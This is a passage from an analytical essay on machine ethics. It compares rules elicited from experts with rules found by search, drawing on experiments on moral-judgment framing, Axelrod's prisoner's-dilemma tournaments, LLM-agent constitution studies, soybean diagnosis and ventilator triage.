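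A more dangerous mismatch is that human rules leave out what any sensible person would do anyway. A porter who has learned to stop for beds knows not to stop on somebody's oxygen tube or between closing lift doors, but a robot following the same rule will stop there unless its designers program it not to. Designers can reduce both problems by asking what each rule is for. If porters stop because people with walking aids stumble when something passes close by, the designers can test in a simulator how close their robot can safely pass.

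### Whether ethicists judge more steadily

Ethicists seldom get the feedback that Kahneman and Klein require, so if their moral judgments are better than other people's, the reason must be training and reflection. For that to be true, according to Tobia and colleagues, philosophers' intuitions would have to differ from those of ordinary people and be less influenced by factors irrelevant to the truth.

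The order in which people read a set of cases can affect how they judge them. *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) found that order affected professional philosophers about as much as it affected two comparison groups. *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) describes a larger experiment that gave philosophers more opportunity to avoid the effect. It recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

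Each participant judged two cases in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, somebody can divert the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. The other case was either Push, in which somebody can push a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which a lever drops a person into its path. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

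On average, participants rated diverting the boxcar at 3.2 if they saw Switch first and at 4.2 if they saw it second. Since 4 was neutral, their average judgment went from slightly good to slightly bad without any change in the facts. The average rating for Push changed much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. Order also affected whether people saw a moral difference between the cases. Of those who saw Switch and Push, 24% gave both acts the same rating when Switch came first, and 45% did so when it came second. For Switch and Drop, the figures were 46% and 70%.

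Philosophers were not detectably steadier than the others. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. Among the remaining philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The specialists' shift looks larger, but the difference could be due to chance.

A second task varied the wording instead of the order. In one version, a disease threatens to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800. Of the philosophers who first read the options described as lives saved, 32% preferred the gamble, compared with 79% of those who first read them described as deaths. The figures for other academics were 43% and 83%.

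Schwitzgebel and Cushman told half the participants to reflect and to consider other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took roughly twice as long, but the effects of order and wording were no smaller. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems, or said they already had a stable opinion, were no less affected.

Some of the shift may be reasonable. Mandel suggested that readers take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200", which would make the certain option more attractive in that wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts familiar with the problem presumably know the numbers are exact, so they should have shifted less, but they didn't.

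In 2012, the order of the cases also changed how many philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which holds that using a person's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. The share was 62% in one order and 46% in the other. The larger experiment did not find this effect. Its figures were 59% and 62%, a difference well within chance. Ethicists' general principles may therefore be steadier than their verdicts on cases, but the evidence is mixed, because seeing Push instead of Drop did change philosophers' views on whether it is worse to harm someone face to face.

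Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople in a preregistered study. Framing influenced both groups overall. The effect was somewhat smaller in the philosophers, but not significantly so. In one scenario, a man can save five swimmers by drawing a shark away from them, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Only laypeople responded significantly to whether the question mentioned the people saved or the person killed. Horvath and Wiegmann acknowledge that this result would not be significant after correcting for multiple tests. They also found little sign of a bias that Tobia and colleagues had reported, in which people judge an act differently depending on whether they imagine doing it or watching it.

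These results matter most for rules learned from a few verdicts. MedEthEx learned its rule about refused treatment from four cases, so a single verdict that depended on the order of the cases could have changed the rule. Designers can show the cases to different ethicists in different orders and set aside any verdict that changes, but they still won't know which verdict is right. The problem is probably worst in close cases, since opinions about Push, which people judged more harshly, barely changed.

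The weights in a rule search have the same weakness, since people's answers about how bad a death is may depend on whether the question mentions lives saved or lives lost.

### The objection from intuition

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim argue that the Andersons' method inherits these faults because it uses ethicists' intuitions as training data. They add that people want self-driving cars largely because human error causes so many accidents, so it would be odd to base a car's ethics on another unreliable human faculty. They also claim that professionals' intuitions are much like everyone else's, but they admit in a footnote that the review they cite studied whether ethicists behave according to their beliefs. The experiments on order and wording support this claim better.

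Their other complaint is that the method cannot help when ethicists disagree. The Andersons reply that machines should be kept out of such cases. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), a paper in which several machine ethicists answer a critic, the Andersons more mildly recommend keeping humans in the loop where people do not agree on the ethics.

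Hooker and Kim answer that not making a choice is itself a choice. This reply is stronger when a machine has less time to act. A care robot unsure whether to report a missed dose can call a nurse, and little is lost while it waits. A car with a child ahead of it has no time to ask for help, and if it does nothing, it keeps going. For such machines, the Andersons' advice can only apply before deployment. Keeping the car off the road also does harm if human drivers would cause more deaths than it would.

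Experienced people often disagree. *A Robot Ethics Dilemma* describes ethics experts as profoundly divided, both on theory and on how to apply it. Specialists who write grading criteria for AI models also face disagreement. For OpenAI's HealthBench, 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria. OpenAI also released a smaller version limited to 34 aspects of a model's behaviour that physicians had validated by consensus. Scores on the smaller version are easier to defend, but limiting a test to points of agreement removes the contested questions, where a model may most need guidance.

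Hooker and Kim propose to derive rules from consistency instead of intuition. An act passes their test only if the person can rationally believe that the reasons for it would still hold if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. Stealing a watch because the shop is unguarded fails, since the shop would lock its watches away if everyone did this.

The result of Hooker and Kim's test depends on how one describes the reasons for an action. They imagine an ambulance driver who uses the siren to get through heavy traffic to a meeting with his boss. The rule "use the siren when traffic makes you late for your boss" would pass the test, because such situations are rare and the city would hardly notice. They reject the rule because, they argue, the driver's real reason must be broader, namely that he is in a hurry and can get away with it. That is plausible, but deciding which description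 gives the real reason takes judgment. The designers of a hospital robot would need the same judgment for every rule they tested, so the test reduces the role of intuition but does not remove it.

### Skill that no rule captures

Some philosophers think the difficulty would remain even if people's memories were accurate and their verdicts stable. John McDowell, drawing on Aristotle, argued that nobody can turn a good person's moral understanding into a code, because anyone who applies the rules mechanically will eventually get a clearly wrong result, however carefully the rules are drafted. Jonathan Dancy added that the same feature can count in favour of one act and against another. Pleasure is usually a reason for an act, for example, but a cruel act is worse if the person doing it enjoys it.

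McDowell claims that there is no complete set of rules for moral skill. This is a stronger claim than the one about tacit knowledge. The newborn-unit nurses couldn't state their cues, but the cues existed, and interviewers found many of them.

If cases are described by a fixed list of features, a table with one entry for each combination of features can reproduce any verdicts, however subtle the person who gave them. So the claim has to be that no fixed list is long enough. For example, the corridor robot is right to stop and raise the alarm for a person on the floor, but not if the person is praying. Its designers can add prayer to the list, but a later case will depend on a feature they haven't listed.

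Understood this way, the argument counts against searched rules at least as much as against elicited ones. A search also works with a fixed list of features, and its utility function is another attempt to codify morality. If nobody can codify moral understanding, that function will rank some outcomes wrongly, and a strong search may select rules that score well because of the mistake. Elicitation has one advantage here, because the porter or ethicist who supplied a rule can look at the new case and object. Designers who use a search have to bring in such a person deliberately.

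Even if McDowell is right that rules will have exceptions, a machine that follows them may still do better than a person. A rule that goes wrong once in 10,000 encounters could be preferable to a tired porter who goes wrong once in 100. McDowell's argument doesn't establish how often exceptions will occur, but a hospital could estimate this by asking porters to review a random sample of the robot's encounters and counting those they would have handled differently.

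## Searched and written rules compared in simulated societies

A few experiments have put searched and written rules into the same simulated world and compared their scores. The best-known early example uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting therefore earns more points in any single round, but two players who keep defecting score much lower than two who keep cooperating.

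### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs that would play this game against each other. *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1987) recounts that game theorists from several disciplines sent 14 entries. Some were intricate, including one that built a statistical model of its opponent and calculated the best reply. The simplest entry, Tit for Tat, won. It cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever its opponent did last. Axelrod circulated the results and held a second tournament, which Tit for Tat also won. The 62 entries came from six countries, most from computer hobbyists and some from professors in fields such as evolutionary biology and physics.

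Axelrod then tried to find good strategies by genetic search. He considered strategies that base each move on the previous three rounds. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible histories, and a string of 64 letters (C for cooperate, D for defect) gives a response to each one. Six more letters describe three imaginary rounds before the first. This gives 2^70 strings, or about 10^21, far too many to test one by one.

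Each search started with 20 random strings and ran for 50 generations. The strategies played against eight entries from the second tournament, which Axelrod chose because a strategy's results against them closely predicted its results against the whole field. He repeated the search 40 times. Most of the searches produced strategies close to Tit for Tat, and the evolved strategies made the same choice as Tit for Tat 95% of the time.

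In 11 of the 40 searches, however, the typical strategy did substantially better, with at least 450 points per game against 428 for Tit for Tat. These strategies defected in the first round to see how the opponent reacted. They then settled into mutual cooperation with most of the opponents they could not exploit, and took advantage of one that they could. None of the submitted programs had done this.

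Axelrod didn't conclude that these strategies were better than Tit for Tat. They suited eight fixed opponents and were probably not robust elsewhere. If successful strategies spread through a population, the opponent they exploited would become rare and their advantage would disappear. Each search could also use the results of 8,000 games against the same opponents that determined its score, whereas each entrant wrote one program without knowing which opponents it would face.

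Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, repeated the exercise with far more opponents. In a tournament of 176 strategies, the top 11 places went to strategies found by search. The best of them averaged 2.955 points per round, against 2.857 for the best human-designed strategy. Tit for Tat won none of the 50,000 repetitions. Unlike Axelrod's most successful strategies, the top performers never defected first, probably because their wider range of training opponents included more that retaliate. But they had trained against some of the opponents they later faced in the tournament. When Harper and colleagues reversed 5% of all moves at random, a human-designed strategy for coping with such errors beat all the strategies found by search.

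Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving programs from that tournament running again. Tit for Tat won 63% of 25,000 reruns and an entry by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so Borufsen's program could have won the original tournament with different random numbers. They also ran a tournament of 272 strategies, in which strategies found by search took 11 of the top 13 places. Borufsen's was the best of the original entries, in 16th place. When 5% of moves were reversed, the best original entry came third.

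In all these tournaments, a strategy's score counts only its own points, so exploiting a weak opponent raises its score. An ethical rule needs a utility function that counts what happens to everyone.

### Six agents and an Overseer

Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, used such a function to search for the constitution of a small simulated society. Six agents, all run by OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-120B, live on a six-by-six grid. Three have to collect 150 units of wood for a shelter, and the other three need 120 units of stone and 30 gems for a market. Each agent sees only the squares around it. In each of 40 turns, it can take one action, such as moving, gathering, depositing, sending a message, stealing or attacking. Every ten turns, an "Overseer" removes the agent that has deposited the least, so at most two are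 left at the end.

Kumar and colleagues score each simulation with the Societal Stability Score,

S = max(0, 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C).

P is productivity, the average share of the two projects that the agents completed. V is the share of agents alive at the end. C is conflict, the number of attacks and thefts divided by ten, capped at 1. The Overseer always removes four agents, so V cannot exceed 1/3 and the highest possible score is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.

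Kumar and colleagues say that the survival term protects the worst-off, but no rule can save an agent from the Overseer. Any constitution that keeps the agents from killing each other earns the same 0.1. Differences in score between reasonably peaceful societies therefore come almost entirely from productivity. The score also leaves out one of the experiment's own conditions for success, that each team have a survivor.

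The search began with hostile rules that told agents to sabotage the other team, hoard resources and look after themselves. These scored 0. A language model received the current rules along with their score, productivity and conflict rate, and wrote an improved version, which the program tested in two simulations. Three populations of ten constitutions evolved side by side, and every five iterations the best fifth of each was copied into the next. The best score rose to 0.254 by the 11th iteration and 0.517 by the 18th. It peaked at 0.577 in the 23rd, when the search found the first of the following rules. The final constitution had seven, in order of priority:

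1. If you are carrying something your team needs, deposit it immediately.
2. Keep your deposits above those of your lowest teammate.
3. If you have nothing to deposit and are standing on something your team needs, gather it.
4. Move towards whatever your team is shortest of.
5. Give any surplus to teammates nearby.
6. Announce a location only if it has at least two units of something useful.
7. Don't attack or steal unless someone has attacked you in the same turn.

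Kumar and colleagues compared this constitution with the hostile rules, with the principles "be helpful, be harmless, be honest", and with five rules written by the language model Claude Opus 4.5. Each score is an average over ten simulations.

| Constitution | Productivity | Conflict | Actions spent on messages and gifts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 26% | 100% | 10.2% | 0.000 |
| Helpful, harmless, honest | 30% | 0% | 62.2% | 0.249 |
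| Written by a model | 51% | 9% | 54.7% | 0.332 |
| Evolved | 91% | 0% | 0.9% | 0.556 |

The evolved constitution does at least as well as the others on productivity, survival and conflict. Any positive weights would therefore put it first.

Agents with the evolved rules hardly ever talked. Kumar and colleagues say this is because agents that all follow the same specific rules can predict each other and don't need messages. That may be part of the reason, but sending a message in this simulator also takes a whole turn. One agent following the "honest" principle used its turn to announce where it had found wood instead of depositing the wood it was carrying. A hospital robot can warn people that it is coming while it keeps moving, so a rule against talking may have little value outside the simulation.

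The evolved rules also have little to do with ethics as most people understand it. The second rule in effect requires each agent to make sure the Overseer removes someone else. The full text of the seventh justifies avoiding conflict as a way to protect the score.

### How strong the competition was

Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the evolved constitution scored 123% higher than the "human-designed" one. But the human-designed constitution consists of general principles with a few lines of explanation, such as the advice to gather resources and help teammates. It did not come from people who had played or studied this game. Someone who watched a few simulations and saw agents chatting while they held wood might well have written "deposit first" too. The experiment compares specific instructions with general advice, so it leaves open whether a search can beat specific instructions from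 a person who knows the task.

Claude's rules are a better comparison, but Claude had less information than the search. Kumar and colleagues say it had full knowledge of the objective. The prompt they print describes the grid, the teams, the actions and the Overseer, but it doesn't mention the Stability Score, and it states that the game has no explicit winner. It also limits agents to carrying one resource at a time, whereas the environment's specification gives them unlimited capacity. Claude had one attempt and no feedback, while the search received scores from about 180 simulations. A fairer test would have given Claude the Stability Score formula and let it revise its rules after seeing them fail, although that would be close to a search itself.

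The search did not always succeed. Three searches with a single population ended at 0.255, 0.364 and 0.536. The worst got stuck on rules that made agents broadcast constantly, and did barely better than "helpful, harmless, honest". A second search with three populations ended at 0.530.

The evolved constitution's score of 0.556 is an average over ten simulations. Two of them came from the search that selected it for scoring well, which inflates the average. If those two averaged the 0.577 recorded during the search, the other eight averaged about 0.551, so the inflation is too small to affect the ranking.

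A more serious problem is that the productivity figures don't fit the published rules, under which an agent gathers one unit per turn. With the Overseer's removals, the six agents have at most 60 + 50 + 40 + 30 = 180 turns in total, so they could not gather more than 180 units even if they never moved or deposited anything. Completing 91% of the two projects takes about 273 units. Either the program let agents gather more at once or the projects were smaller than stated. The ranking of the four constitutions may still be right, since they presumably all ran on the same program, but nobody could reproduce the scores from the description.

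### Rules that the agents voted for

Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026), in *Internal vs. External*, tested evolved constitutions against ones the agents wrote for themselves. All three had also worked on the first study. They ran 180 simulations, half to compare the methods in three settings and half to see what happens when the incentives change.

One setting was the grid, now with 80 turns. Another was a public goods game, in which six players receive 10 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a shared pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among all six. If everyone contributes everything, each player gets 15 tokens. A player who keeps all 10 while the others contribute everything gets 22.5, and the others get 12.5. Players can also pay to punish each other, and each token they spend takes three from the target. In the third setting, traders with private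 stocks and private goals offer each other exchanges. The Overseer removes the poorest player or the least successful trader every 10 rounds.

The agents that wrote their own rules were copies of GPT-OSS-120B and started with no rules. Every ten turns, each could propose up to two amendments, and the group adopted those that won a majority. No human experts took part, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about rules from experienced people.

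| Setting | No rules | Voted rules | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Public goods | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |

The numbers are average Stability Scores over ten simulations. On the grid and in the public goods game, the worst simulation with evolved rules scored higher than the best one with voted rules. In trading, the differences were no larger than chance would produce. Niranjani and colleagues suggest that bargaining depends on what each partner wants, so no general rule helps much. The evolved trading rules were correspondingly cautious. Under one of them, for example, agents accept an offer of something they need if they can afford it. However, ten simulations per method could easily miss a small benefit.

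The voters were at a disadvantage for reasons unrelated to voting. They had no rules for the first ten of 40 rounds, and they voted without discussion. The search received the formula for the score, while voters are asked only, in the printed instructions, whether an amendment would improve stability and cooperation.

The grid simulations come closest to replicating the first study, because they use the same seven evolved rules on new random maps. Agents could now send a message and act in the same turn, so talking no longer took time away from acting. Productivity was again about 92%. This result supports the rules, but it comes from the same team and the same language model, and there seems to be no independent replication yet.

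The longer game also exposed a weakness in the score. With a removal every ten turns, no agent survived any grid simulation. A society with no survivors still scored 0.458, much more than the 0.249 that "helpful, harmless, honest" received in the first study with two survivors.

### When contributing destroys value

The evolved constitution for the public goods game requires agents to contribute all ten tokens every round, announce that they will do so, and spend one token punishing anyone who contributed less. These rules work well when the pool is multiplied by 1.5. Niranjani and colleagues lowered the multiplier without changing the constitution, first to 1, where contributing only moves tokens around, and then to 0.75, where it destroys a quarter of every token contributed. At 0.75, if every agent contributes everything, each gets 7.5 tokens per round instead of the 10 they would keep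 if nobody contributed.

The evolved rules went from best to worst at a multiplier of 0.75, scoring 0.477 against 0.536 for voted rules and 0.513 for no rules. A new search at that multiplier might well have found the rule "contribute nothing", so the failure comes from using old rules in a new environment.

Niranjani and colleagues conclude that voted rules track the incentives, because agents with voted rules scored higher than agents without rules at every multiplier. The appendix gives a reason to doubt this. It defines productivity in the public goods game as the agents' average wealth divided by the wealth they would have if everyone contributed everything. This yardstick shrinks with the multiplier. If agents contribute a share c of their tokens, the multiplier is m and nobody punishes anyone, productivity works out as

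P = 0.75 × [c + (1 − c)/m].

The factor 0.75 comes from the Overseer, because the six agents play an average of 30 of the 40 rounds. When c is 1, P is 0.75 and S is 0.475 whatever the multiplier is. When c is 0.5, the score rises as the multiplier falls, even though the agents have not changed their behaviour. The last column of this table gives the scores of such agents, calculated from the formula.

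| Multiplier | No rules | Voted rules | Evolved rules | Always contribute half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 | 0.413 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 | 0.538 |

Agents that always contribute half would also score higher than agents without rules at every multiplier, even though they never adapt. The voting agents may have adapted to the change, but their lead isn't proof that they did. Their lead also shrank from 0.048 to 0.023 as the multiplier fell.

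When the multiplier fell from 1.5 to 0.75, the evolved rules became the worst choice, because they made agents lose tokens that they could have kept. The income of agents who contributed everything halved, from 15 tokens per round to 7.5, but their Stability Score rose slightly, from 0.470 to 0.477. Someone who monitored only the score would have had no reason to replace the rules. The misspecified utility appears only after the environment changes, because at a multiplier of 1.5 full contribution is the best the group can do.

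### Punishment with and without rules

The search produced a rule that makes agents pay to punish those who contribute too little. Experiments with people have long found that this kind of punishment sustains cooperation, but no one proposed such a rule in any of the 30 deliberations. Niranjani and colleagues consider this absence their strongest qualitative finding, and suggest that a group governing itself is reluctant to sanction its own members.

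The figure of 30 is less impressive than it sounds because it includes ten trading simulations, where agents had no way to punish anyone, and ten on the grid, where they could only attack or steal. The definition also covers only agents who spend their own resources to punish others. In 29 of the 30 deliberations, the agents adopted some other penalty, such as a smaller share of resources for those who contributed too little. They seem to have had no objection to sanctions, but they assumed that somebody else would impose them, and the program didn't include anyone who could do so.

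It is also unclear whether the evolved punishment rule did any good. Everyone was instructed to contribute ten tokens, so there was almost nobody to punish. That instruction alone might have scored just as well, and running the simulation without the punishment rule would test this.

The agents without a punishment rule seem to have punished each other anyway. The appendix reports zero conflict in every public goods simulation, where conflict means the share of tokens spent on punishment, but its other figures contradict this. At a multiplier of 1, contributing neither creates nor destroys tokens, so productivity should be 0.75 however much the agents contribute. It was almost exactly 0.75 with the evolved rules but averaged 0.65 without rules. The agents without rules must therefore have lost about 13% of their wealth, and punishment is the only thing in the published rules that could have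 destroyed it.

The first of these simulations had a productivity of 0.643, which would give a Stability Score of 0.4215 without any conflict, but the reported score is 0.416. If the agents spent 64 tokens on punishment, they destroyed 256 tokens in all, which would explain both the productivity and the reported score.

With voted rules, productivity at a multiplier of 1 averaged 0.73. If the published rules are complete, the entire advantage of voting over having no rules at this multiplier came from less punishment. The agents that voted never made punishment a rule, but they punished less than agents with no rules.

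In both studies, all the agents in a simulation follow the same constitution, so neither tests what happens when cooperative agents meet others with different rules. *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (2026) tests this with two factions, one starting with a cooperative constitution and the other with a free-riding one. The search improves each constitution in turn against the latest version of the other. In one variant, it rewards the second faction only for lowering the first faction's Stability Score.

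## Searched and expert rules compared in diagnosis and triage

None of the constitutions in those simulated societies came from people with long experience of the task. But a few studies in farming and medicine compare experts' rules with rules that a program found. The older studies concern diagnosis, where every case has a right answer, and the newer ones concern the moral decision of who gets a ventilator when there are too few.

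### Soybean diseases

In 1980, Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky published the classic experiment, which compared two sets of rules for a program that diagnoses soybean diseases. Plant pathologists stated one set, and a learning program called AQ11 derived the other from diagnosed cases. Each case described a plant by 35 features, such as the rainfall, the state of the stem and the colour of any cankers (sores on the stem). The experiment covered 15 diseases, with 290 cases for learning and 340 for testing.

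The learned rules ranked the correct disease first in about 98% of the test cases, compared with about 72% for the pathologists' rules. However, according to Ben-David and Mandel's *Classification Accuracy* (1995), AQ11 also used some knowledge from experts, so the comparison was not purely between a machine and experts.

About ten years later, Marion Edwards of the University of Buckingham tried to reproduce the results using the data in a public archive at the University of California, Irvine, but could not, even with simple rules. Bloedorn (1992), in *Soybean data explanation*, sent Edwards's notes to the archive. In 144 of the 340 test cases, the record listed both a normal stem and lodging, meaning that the plant had bent over. Another 39 records listed no cankers but gave a canker colour. Edwards concluded that somebody had probably swapped "yes" and "no" for lodging, and swapping them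 back left only four contradictions between stem and lodging. In her own analysis, the program's suggestions included the correct disease in 82.9% of cases before the corrections and 83.0% after, averaged over the diseases.

Two of the pathologists' rules also looked wrong. Their rule for rhizoctonia root rot required less rain than normal, but all ten test plants with that disease had received more than normal. This may have been a misprint, but a machine would still have followed it. For phyllosticta leaf spot, the pathologists' rule required normal or high rainfall, while the learned rule required normal or low. The archive's cases fitted the learned rule, but a second file from Michalski's group fitted the pathologists' rule, so Edwards could not tell whether the experts or the data were wrong.

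These two rules probably explain only a small part of the 26-point gap. The test set had ten plants with each disease, so if both rules missed all their own cases, accuracy would fall by 20 cases out of 340, or about 6 percentage points. The rules could account for more of the gap only if they also misdiagnosed plants with other diseases.

### Students who graded lecturers

Ben-David and Mandel ran a similar comparison in which the learning programs received no expert knowledge. Their subjects were business students, who were experienced at rating lecturers. Each student graded 100 imaginary lecturers on a five-step scale, based on four features such as teaching method and attitude towards students, and then wrote if-then rules meant to reproduce those grades. Sixty students heard the instructions, but only 14 completed both parts to their own satisfaction.

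The programs learned from 70% of each student's grades and predicted the other 30%. The table gives the mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and actual grades.

| Source of the prediction | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.319 |
| Linear regression | 0.533 |
| OLM, a program that learns from examples | 0.551 |
| The student's own rules | 1.269 |

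The neural network predicted each of the 14 students' grades more accurately than the student's own rules did. On average, the students' rules were also less accurate than guessing the mean grade of 1.75 every time. The grades had a standard deviation of 0.99, so that guess would have had an error of about 0.98.

Incomplete rules may be part of the reason. Four features with five levels each give 625 possible lecturers, but the average student wrote only 13 rules, and Ben-David and Mandel do not explain what they did when no rule applied. They also warn that the students were not experienced decision-makers and did not revise their rules after the first draft. An interviewer who went through the mismatches with each student would probably have obtained better rules.

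The result agrees with the soybean experiment. Both suggest that designers get better rules by collecting an experienced person's verdicts than by asking that person to state a rule. Neither is evidence for rule search in the sense used here, because the programs learned from people's verdicts, which is also a form of elicitation.

### The limits of labelled answers

A program that fits rules to labelled answers copies any consistent bias in the labels. Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. Suppose 50 of 1,000 fields have a disease that destroys the crop. A rule that always answers "healthy" is right 95% of the time, but the farmers lose 50 crops. A rule that detects all 50 diseased fields but raises false alarms in 100 healthy ones is right only 90% of the time, and the farmers spray 150 fields. If a lost crop costs as much as 20 sprayings, the more accurate rule costs the farmers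 nearly seven times as much as the other. A utility function would include the costs of both lost crops and spraying.

In triage, a patient's record can't show whether that patient should get a ventilator, because the answer depends on who else needs it. Designers therefore have to score the outcomes for all the patients together.

### How New York wrote its ventilator rules

The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015) set out the state's plan for a shortage of ventilators, machines that help patients breathe. The Task Force, which includes doctors, lawyers, clergy and a philosopher, published a draft with the state's health department in 2007. A workgroup of people from medicine and ethics began refining the clinical procedure in 2009, and the Task Force held 13 focus groups around the state in 2011. Han and Koch (2020) write in *Clinical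 and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* that the revision aimed to reflect the public's values and to support the procedure with clinical evidence.

The main goal is to save the most lives. The Task Force counts a life as saved if the patient survives the present illness, regardless of how many years they live afterwards. It also names five ethical components: the duty to care for patients, the duty to manage scarce resources responsibly, the duty to plan, distributive justice and transparency. It uses "distributive justice" to mean applying the procedure broadly and consistently, so that it is fair to all.

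The Task Force rejected several simpler rules. It decided against first come, first served and against a lottery as the main method, because such methods are often subjective or do not help save the most lives. It rejected old age as a criterion because it would discriminate against the elderly. But being 17 or younger can break a tie between patients with equal chances of survival, because the public strongly prefers to save children.

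The procedure has three steps. Staff first identify patients who would die almost immediately even with aggressive treatment. They then rank the others by risk of death. After 48 and 120 hours, they check whether each patient on a ventilator is improving. A patient who is not improving can lose the ventilator to someone with higher priority. The treating doctor supplies the medical data, but a triage officer or committee with no direct contact with the patient makes the decision.

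The Task Force acknowledged that nobody had tested the procedure in a real shortage. Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues (2020), in *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*, found guidelines in only 26 states, and these varied significantly between states. A searched rule that does better than New York's has therefore outperformed one committee's rule, and another committee's rule might have done better.

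### A decision tree found by search

During the first wave of COVID-19, three hospitals in the Bronx put 807 COVID-19 patients on ventilators, of whom 264 survived and 543 died. The hospitals never ran out of ventilators, so their records show what happened to each of these patients with one. Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues (2021) used these records to search for a better triage rule in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage*.

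The model describes a patient's state by the SOFA score and whether it has risen or fallen since the last check. The score runs from 0 to 24 and measures how badly six organ systems are failing. Staff decide at the same three times as in New York's procedure: when the patient first needs a ventilator, after 48 hours and after 120 hours. Each time, they either give the patient a ventilator (or let them keep it) or exclude them.

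Grand-Clément and colleagues took the probability of moving from one state to another from the records. They had to assume the chance that an excluded patient dies, because no doctor had removed a ventilator early. Their clinical colleagues considered 90% or 95% reasonable, and the main results use 99%.

The utility function assigns a cost of 1 if a patient survives and 100 if the patient dies. Each further period on a ventilator multiplies the cost by 1.1, to discourage long use of a scarce machine. If staff excluded the patient, the cost of survival is 1.5 times higher and the cost of death is 1.5 times lower.

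The last adjustment is a moral choice, because it assigns a penalty of 66.7 to a death after exclusion and 100 to a death on a ventilator. The model follows one patient at a time, with nobody else waiting for the ventilator, so it needs a discount like this to represent the shortage. If q is a patient's chance of dying on the ventilator within the first period, treatment has an expected penalty of 1 + 99q and exclusion has an expected penalty of about 66. Exclusion therefore has the lower expected penalty when q exceeds about 66%.

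Grand-Clément and colleagues report that they got the same trees when they varied the factor of 1.5 between 1 and 5. This is surprising because, by the same calculation, the threshold should fall from 99% to less than 20% over that range.

The search then looks for a small decision tree for each of the three times, using dynamic programming. It starts with the last decision and works backwards. At each step it chooses the tree that minimises the sum, over all states s, of

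c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × v(s′).

Here a is the act that the tree assigns to state s, and c(s, a) is any immediate cost. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the patient moves to state s′, and v(s′) is the expected cost from there on, given the later trees that the search has already chosen. The best early decision depends on the later decisions, which change when they have to fit into a tree. A simpler method that found the best policy of any kind and then fitted trees to it would not account for this change.

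The sum weights every state equally, however rare, because the number of patients who reach a state depends on earlier decisions that the search has not yet made. The search therefore does not always find the best possible set of trees. The trees it finds are very easy to read, though. They exclude patients with a score of 11 or more at first, and those with 10 or more at later checks.

Grand-Clément and colleagues tested this rule by replaying the wave with fewer ventilators, using 100 random samples of the patients. With 180 ventilators, the average results were as follows.

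| Policy | Deaths | Deaths above the actual 543 |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 585.3 | 42.3 |
| New York guidelines | 582.9 | 39.9 |
| Searched tree | 574.1 | 31.1 |
| Best policy in the model, without the tree restriction | 568.5 | 25.5 |

The searched tree prevented about 22% of the excess deaths under New York's guidelines. Using a readable rule instead of the unrestricted policy led to between five and six more deaths. At other levels of supply, New York's guidelines again did little better than first come, first served. The hospitals never used more than 253 ventilators for COVID-19 patients at once, so all the policies should give similar results as the supply approaches that number.

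The tree did worse when it also used age. It excluded an average of 233.5 patients instead of 191.7, and more people died. Grand-Clément and colleagues suggest two explanations. The more convincing one is that with more features, each state contains fewer patients, so the estimated probabilities are less accurate. Gigerenzer made the same argument about investing. Grand-Clément and colleagues also suggest that age may be a poor predictor, but in their records the survivors were on average six years younger than those who died.

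### Whether the comparison was fair

The search had an advantage because it used data on COVID-19, whereas the Task Force wrote for an influenza pandemic years earlier. Grand-Clément and colleagues chose their tree using records of the same patients on whom they tested it. They report no test on other patients, so the tree's lead may be inflated. The inflation is probably modest, since a rule with one threshold per decision has little room for overfitting.

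A bigger concern is how they turned New York's guidelines into a program. There, patients with a score between 1 and 7 have the highest priority on arrival, those with 8 to 11 come next, and those above 11 come last. Patients with a score of 0 also come last. The Task Force meant that category for people who do not need a ventilator, but every patient in the records had needed one. During a shortage, a patient with a score of 0 would therefore get no ventilator and would almost certainly die.

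At least a quarter of the patients had a score of 0 or 1 when they went on a ventilator, so this may have happened fairly often. It could explain why more than 40% of the patients whom the New York rule excluded on arrival would have survived with a ventilator, compared with 32.7% of all patients. The rule did worse on arrival than picking people at random. A triage officer would probably have noticed that somebody struggling to breathe needed a ventilator whatever the score, which might have reduced the tree's lead over the guidelines.

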